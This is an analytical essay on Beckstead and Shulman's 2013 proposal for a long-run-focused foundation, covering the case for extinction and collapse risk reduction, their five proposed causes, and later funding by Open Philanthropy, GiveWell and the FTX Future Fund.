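According to the EA Forum article, a common argument for broad work is that it seems to have a better historical record. But a targeted project can do more good per dollar where few others are working. If almost nobody has studied a danger, the first few million dollars may achieve a lot, whereas the same amount would make little difference to a country's education budget. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney later asked whether the ways to improve the far future are numerous enough to matter in nearly every decision. They argued that the standard arguments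 for longtermism do not establish this, but left open whether it is true.

### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Existential risk has the clearest link to the long run because extinction would prevent everything humanity could have done later. The long-run effects of making a country richer are harder to trace, since the benefit to people in 10,000 years depends on what the country does with the money, what its neighbours do and whether any of the gains last.

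The case for reducing this risk does not have to depend on astronomical numbers. Karnofsky once suggested valuing the prevention of extinction at only about five times the world's current population. Beckstead thought this would make refuges, in which some people could survive a disaster, obviously not worth building, until he did the calculation. With 10 billion people, preventing certain extinction would count as saving 50 billion lives. If the risk is 1% and a $1 billion refuge removes a thousandth of that risk, the refuge saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. Having looked into refuges, he doubted that they would work this well. But the calculation shows that the result can depend more on how effective a refuge is than on whether the future holds billions of lives or trillions.

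To explain why permanent collapse is so much worse than a temporary one, Beckstead and Shulman cited a passage at the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the second difference was greater.

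In a world of 10 billion people, the smaller war kills 9.9 billion and the larger one kills all 10 billion, a difference of 100 million. But if a trillion more people would otherwise be born, the larger war also prevents those trillion lives, about a hundred times the number of people the smaller war kills. This calculation assumes that the survivors of the smaller war rebuild and that humanity has the same future it would have had without the war.

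Bostrom had summed up the practical lesson of such reasoning as "Minimize existential risk!" In May 2013, Beckstead argued that it instead supported making the long-term future go as well as possible, in every respect that depends on what happens earlier. In a later exchange with Karnofsky, he imagined people handling climate change badly and making the whole future 1% worse without causing extinction. The loss would be as great as that from a 1% chance of extinction now.

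The correction matters less if "existential risk" covers anything that leaves humanity far short of its potential. Karnofsky pointed out in 2014 that almost any contribution to human empowerment might then count as reducing that risk. The slogan would be right, but it would no longer be much use to a donor deciding what to fund.

Many people who cared about the distant future focused almost entirely on extinction, because they expected humanity to recover from anything less. Beckstead (2015) questioned that assumption in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, written for Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs. He compared disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people with disasters that kill everyone, and argued for working on both.

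Beckstead multiplies the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. If the first is 10% and the second is 5%, the risk to humanity's potential is 0.5%, the same as from a 0.5% chance of extinction. These figures are invented, but Beckstead guessed that the risks from such disasters and from extinction were roughly comparable for most threats, with advanced AI as a possible exception.

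He could not say how likely recovery was, though he thought it significantly more likely than not. Historians and economists disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened. The historian David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialisation were close to inevitable, while the economic historian Joel Mokyr thought industrialisation had needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed that culture might stop scientific progress for a long time.

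Past disasters offer little reassurance that humanity would fully recover from a global catastrophe. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so there was less progress to disrupt. The two world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic each killed about 5% of the world's population or less. Beckstead compared humanity to a sapling tended by someone who knows little about trees. Cutting off 40% of its branches might not kill it, but the gardener could not be sure it would still grow into a great redwood.

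He described several ways a disaster could do lasting damage without killing everyone. Science might stall for so long that another catastrophe struck before it recovered, or an authoritarian government might take over and use new technology to make its power permanent. People might also have to make decisions about dangerous technology in a poorer and more violent world. He considered whether a disaster might serve as a warning, but doubted that it would help much with other threats, since the 1918 pandemic gave people a reason to prepare for pandemics but not for nuclear war.

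The argument makes the choice easier for a donor who is unsure about the long-run view, since preventing a pandemic that would kill hundreds of millions is worthwhile on almost any view. But it depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If the chance of permanent damage in the example is 0.1% instead of 5%, extinction becomes a threat fifty times as great as the pandemic. There is no good evidence for either number.

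### Survival and the quality of the future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord later looked for a formal way to compare different kinds of lasting change. He considers futures that range from extinction within a century to trillions of years across billions of worlds. One can picture each future as a curve showing how well things are going at each moment, with the area under it as the total value. Preventing extinction makes the curve longer, a lasting improvement makes it higher, and faster progress moves it earlier.

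If civilisation will last another million years at a steady level, making it permanently 1% better is worth as much as adding 10,000 years. Cutting the immediate risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth the same. Bringing progress forward by a year is worth only about one extra year, and only if civilisation doesn't also end a year earlier.

Shulman's warning that influence can fade matters for this comparison. If a 1% improvement fades at 0.1% a year, it is worth about ten extra years rather than 10,000. That may still beat a one-year gain in speed, but it is far less valuable than an equal reduction in extinction risk.

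In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues for work that makes good futures even better, which he contrasts with avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. He presents this work as a complement to preventing catastrophes, because people could survive and still achieve far less than they might have.

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives will on average be 20% as good as the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 18% of the best possible value. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 20%, but improving the surviving futures from 20% to 30% would raise it to 27%. These figures measure the potential gains but not how much a donor could achieve with a given sum. It may be much easier to reduce the risk of a pandemic than to make civilisation permanently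 better.

The case for concentrating on survival also gets stronger the more likely people are to reach a very good future without help. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series, compares reaching such a future to an expedition to a small and distant island. The ship may still arrive if its crew can navigate well and are trying to get there. Similarly, animals evolved flight more than once because natural selection favoured it.

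## The five causes and what became of them

Beckstead and Shulman did not rank their five causes. They listed forecasting before philanthropic infrastructure in their summary and after it in the fuller account. Artificial intelligence appeared in the list only as an example of a dangerous technology under global catastrophic risk, not as a separate cause.

### Immigration reform

Beckstead and Shulman used "immigration reform" to mean loosening restrictions on migration to rich countries with strong political institutions, especially for people from poor countries with weak ones. They wanted more high-skilled migration and more migration in general because they believed many workers in poor countries could produce far more in rich ones, so the world wastes much of its human capital. They thought this claim had unusually strong support from basic economic theory and a large majority of economists.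 The objections they found most plausible concerned the political feasibility of reform and the political and cultural effects of migration.

A donor who cares only about the next few decades would also find this reasoning persuasive. Suppose a worker who produces $2,000 a year at home would produce $20,000 abroad, and a $5 million campaign has a 5% chance of getting a country to admit 10,000 such workers a year sooner. The expected gain is $9 million in extra output, and much of it would go to people who had been poor.

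The long-run case is less direct. One reader supported the cause but did not see why a higher GDP would do much for the distant future, where safety seemed more important. This reader guessed that migration would help mainly by encouraging countries to cooperate in good faith, making them less likely to take dangerous steps on their own. That is possible, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it. The economist who had asked about discount rates was unsure what, if anything, a donor could achieve by funding immigration advocacy.

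Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has supported a more modest version of the idea. It recommended $900,000 for the Fund for Global Talent Mobility, to help more high-skilled people use existing routes into the United States, and classed the grant as innovation policy. This approach avoids the problem of political feasibility but leaves the legal limits on migration unchanged.

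### Philanthropic infrastructure

Philanthropic infrastructure meant organisations that help people do good without committing them to a particular cause. Beckstead and Shulman's examples included GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and groups that ask people to pledge donations. They wanted to build up money and talent that could later go to whichever causes turned out to be best. The field was also growing, so they thought early investments might bring in much more money and talent.

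A donor focused on the short run could accept all of this, because the argument depends only on uncertainty about which causes are best and a reasonable hope of learning more.

The field has grown a great deal. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. The $1 billion commitment in the title came from Coefficient Giving.

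Most of that money pays for health programmes. Donors spend much less on building the infrastructure that delivers it. Coefficient Giving has made over 60 grants, worth more than $30 million, through a fund for effective giving and careers that it started in 2022. In 2026 it nearly tripled the money available to this fund, and reported that the organisations in the fund's portfolio had moved about $300 million in 2025. They would probably have raised some of that without the fund's help.

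The growth has helped long-run donors less than one would expect from these figures. The fund's work on giving raises money for global health and development, and donors who give for bednets have not agreed to have their money spent on preventing nuclear war. The fund also helps people move into careers that do more good, and those people can change causes more easily.

### Improved forecasting

Beckstead and Shulman also wanted to look into funding the forecasting methods they had proposed for their own foundation. When they wrote, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, was sponsoring a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock's Good Judgment Project was winning it. Beckstead and Shulman thought better forecasts would help governments and businesses with many kinds of decisions, and over several years would leave the world better prepared for major challenges. They said they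 knew little about whether existing organisations could use more money.

A better forecast helps when it changes a decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a vaccine stockpile that would prevent $20 billion of losses in a pandemic. The stockpile is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 5%. Correcting an estimate from 2% to 3% wouldn't change the decision, but correcting it from 3% to 8% would. A short-run donor would also value better forecasts, but the long-run view adds a reason to concentrate on forecasts about threats that could do permanent damage.

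Coefficient Giving set up a Forecasting Fund that paid for forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to use forecasts in high-stakes decisions. It closed the fund on 30 March 2026 but continues to make important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Its grantmakers often estimate the probability that a grant will achieve a particular goal and use the results to improve their judgement, much as Beckstead and Shulman proposed for their foundation.

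### Global catastrophic risk

This cause covered work on specific threats of human extinction, such as asteroids, extreme climate change and nuclear winter. Beckstead and Shulman's examples of useful work included disease surveillance, campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, and ways to turn cellulose into food if harvests failed. They also took seriously the view, which they called unusual, that some of the greatest risks would come from technologies that might emerge this century, such as advanced AI and biological weapons, though they added that such technologies could also bring massive benefits.

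Beckstead and Shulman chose the cause mainly because preventing extinction is clearly connected to the distant future and few donors were trying to do it. They estimated that the area, excluding climate change, received around 0.1% of foundation spending. Little of that money went to work that distinguished between a large catastrophe and one that would change humanity's long-run prospects.

Of the five causes, reducing extinction risk depends most on the long-run view for its priority, but a short-run donor also has some reason to support it. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, cutting the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A donor who could otherwise save a life for $5,000 should be willing to pay up to $40 million for that cut, or about $5 billion if a trillion future lives also count.

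AI now receives far more of this money than its place in the essay would suggest. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. It directed more than $1 billion in total that year, so technical AI safety received less than a sixth. Its biosecurity team works on the threat from mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The team also works on protective equipment, safer buildings, detecting unknown pathogens, and rapid treatments and vaccines.

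EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, has gone further. It announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

### Meta-research

Meta-research is the study of how scientists do research and how they could do it better. For example, a funder might pay laboratories to repeat published experiments to check the results. Beckstead and Shulman called the cause "research integrity" in their summary and relied on GiveWell's explanation of it. They thought improvements could speed up science and make it easier for outsiders to learn what is known in a field.

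Shulman had already made a short-run case for faster science in *High Impact Science*, a 2011 article reprinted in *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (Carey, 2015). His example was malaria, which killed about 781,000 people in 2009. If progress will eventually end these deaths, reaching each stage a year sooner would save 781,000 lives, a day sooner would save 2,139, and 40 seconds sooner would save one. Shulman also cited a panel's estimate that raising annual spending on HIV vaccine research from $900 million to $1 billion would bring a vaccine forward by about five months.

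Beckstead and Shulman wrote that policymakers' understanding of existing science matters more, relative to simply speeding science up, from a long-run perspective than from a short-run one. A reform that doubled the speed of research but didn't improve governments' understanding of it might appeal more to a health donor than to Beckstead and Shulman.

Coefficient Giving launched a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund in 2025. Its purpose is much broader than meta-research, so not all of the money should count toward this cause.

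### The question about AI

One reader asked why Beckstead and Shulman thought AI was imminent enough to be comparable with the other existential risks on their list. Shulman replied that the comments were not the place to go into detail, but he recommended Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book and described two surveys.

Researchers had sent the first survey to the 100 most-cited people in AI. The respondents' median estimate put the arrival of advanced AI well within the century, and they gave it a substantial chance of arriving in the next few decades. Taken literally, their estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes would make AI the largest existential risk, though Shulman noted that some respondents might have counted lesser harms.

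The Future of Humanity Institute conducted the other survey among experts at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. In their median estimates, the experts rated AI as more likely to cause human extinction this century than nuclear war or engineered pandemics. But they thought those two threats were more likely than AI to kill at least a billion people.

These answers are consistent. Suppose nuclear war has a 10% chance of killing a billion people, but only one such war in a hundred would kill everyone. Its extinction risk is 0.1%. If AI has a 2% chance of killing a billion people, and half of those catastrophes would kill everyone, its extinction risk is 1%. That is ten times as high as for nuclear war, even though AI is only a fifth as likely to kill a billion people. A donor who doubts that humanity would recover from a nuclear war should rate the two threats closer in importance.

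Shulman warned that expert opinion on such questions was "not terribly reliable". People tend to be too confident in their estimates, so he suggested giving more weight to the possibilities that AI arrives much sooner or much later than expected. He also thought the experts might be too optimistic, which would make them expect AI too early and underestimate its dangers. The Oxford survey's sample could also have been skewed, since people who attend a conference on catastrophic risks may worry about them more than other experts do.

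He supported the comparison with other evidence as well as surveys. The record of past asteroid strikes and eruptions shows that extinction-level natural disasters are extremely rare. He reported that climate scientists considered human extinction very unlikely even after a nuclear winter or severe carbon emissions. Large biological weapons programmes might one day be able to cause human extinction, but a pathogen that could end civilisation would be much harder to make than one that caused a catastrophe. These arguments show that several other risks are low, but the claim that the risk from AI is high still depended largely on expert judgement.

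Another reader thought the path to advanced AI was so unpredictable that no action was yet justified. The later history of the field is evidence against this. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a summer programme that some students affiliated with a Stanford existential risk initiative were running as a side project. The grant did not require anyone to predict in detail how AI would develop. The first group of what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. However, Coefficient chose this example because it had gone well, and a successful training programme does not show that AI has become safer.

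The question of timing looks very different in late 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, admitted in March that people who expected rapid progress had made much more accurate predictions than he had. New models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most AI experts had predicted, and superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had been even less accurate than the experts. This raises doubts about the essay's forecasting cause, because it suggests that skill at predicting political events may not carry over to a technology changing this fast.

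Rapid progress has largely resolved the reader's doubt about whether AI was imminent enough. But people still have to rely mostly on argument and judgement, as Shulman did, to estimate how likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity.

### Beckstead at Open Philanthropy

Beckstead soon became a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. When Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, he was dividing most of his time between biology grants and grants to support effective altruism, including the people in it particularly concerned with existential risk. The effective altruism grants were close to what the essay called philanthropic infrastructure.

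The largest science funding up to then fit the five causes less neatly. It went to Target Malaria, which was developing genetic methods of eliminating malaria; Impossible Foods, which makes alternatives to animal products; and Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, for better ways of imaging the brain. In all three cases the money paid directly for research or products and was not meant to reform how scientists work.

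Beckstead said he mostly did not know how his grants had gone, because he had recommended almost all of them in the previous year and a half and many had no obvious short-term results. Over the years he had become less sceptical of targeted attempts to improve the future. He thought the case for reducing catastrophic risk was more straightforward than the case for improving people's decisions in general, though he still considered Tetlock's work plausibly good.

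Open Philanthropy did not adopt the single standard of success that Beckstead and Shulman had proposed. In early 2018 it set out a plan to divide its money between "worldviews", meaning sets of beliefs about morality and evidence that may be impossible to test. It expected to give at least half to work judged by its effects on civilisation's long-term prospects, and about a tenth to straightforward charity, probably on GiveWell's recommendations. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and the same on scientific research.

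One of its examples shows why it wanted to avoid a common scale. Suppose campaigns against cages for hens improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, while a health charity spends $500 to improve one human year by an equivalent amount. The campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar if a chicken's year counts for 0.5% as much as a human's, and no good if chickens don't count at all. A funder that compared everything on one scale could therefore move its whole budget because of a guess about how much chickens count.

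The same problem arises with the distant future, where the numbers are even larger. Dividing the money lets a funder take the long-run view seriously without being sure of it. But nobody has a formula for the shares, so the funder still has to make the difficult judgement about how much the future matters when it sets its budget.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Beckstead became the head of the FTX Future Fund, a foundation much closer to the one in the essay. The fund announced that it would make grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

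Its areas of interest only partly matched the essay's causes. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $50 million went to AI and to biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, which would fall under the essay's category of global catastrophic risk. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, the closest match to the essay's philanthropic infrastructure cause.

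The other three causes were less prominent. Forecasting fell under "epistemic institutions", which received $8 million. Neither immigration nor meta-research was an area of its own, though the Fund's project ideas included advocacy for high-skilled immigration. The Fund had also added areas outside the five causes, such as relations between great powers and the governance of space. AI received 76 of the 262 grants, more than any other area, though biological risk received more money.

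Like Beckstead and Shulman, the FTX Future Fund did not list its areas in order of priority. When a reader asked how economic growth compared with work on AI or biosecurity, the Fund said it had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks and that its staff disagreed about the order.

The Fund also shared the essay's emphasis on learning, but it mainly wanted to learn about methods of giving. It gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants on its behalf, and by mid-June they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. It also accepted applications from anyone for three weeks, received over 1,700, and funded 69 of them for $27 million. The Fund judged that this open call went somewhat worse than expected. Its own staff found 25 projects, which received $73 million, more than half of the money. Beckstead and Shulman had planned small experiments to find out which causes were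 best, but the Fund's tests could show only which methods were good for finding projects in areas it had already chosen.

The Fund did not have time to learn much about results before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the Fund's whole team had resigned. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that had funded their work. They expected the Fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

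The checks that Beckstead and Shulman proposed in 2013 dealt with a foundation's judgement about causes and grants. Better forecasts of what grantees would achieve could not have protected the grantees from a donor whose money disappeared.

### The essay's influence

The essay did not become one of the standard introductions to effective altruism. Carey's handbook, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in 2015, includes an article by each author but leaves this one out. Shulman's article is on science, and Beckstead's is *Preventing Human Extinction*, which he wrote with Peter Singer and Matt Wage. The extinction article argues for reducing extinction risk without asking readers to imagine running a foundation, so it may have suited beginners better.

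The comments on the essay include automatic notices of links from five later posts, one of which is the endorsement by 80,000 Hours. These links are some evidence that the essay had readers, but we can infer little from them about whether it changed anyone's spending.

A year later, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar case in *Why long-run focused effective altruism is more common sense* (2014), without naming the essay. He recommended introducing people to a moderate version of the long-run view, with scientific research, catastrophic risks, global health and prison reform as examples. He thought the view became unintuitive only when people added further beliefs, such as that AI was the most pressing existential risk. Shulman commented that the principles of the long-run view were less intuitive, even if it sometimes led to more widely supported projects. Other readers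 asked what someone with a thousand dollars should fund instead of bednets, and one said they had asked quite a few people without yet hearing an impressive answer.

Large funders have since put a lot of money into several of the essay's causes, but this does not show that they got the idea from it. Karnofsky had published his article on strategic cause selection the year before, and Coefficient Giving still draws on that article to explain how it chooses causes. GiveWell Labs was already investigating most of the five areas. Beckstead's later jobs let him influence funding much more directly, and he could have brought the same views to those jobs from his dissertation even if he had never written the essay.
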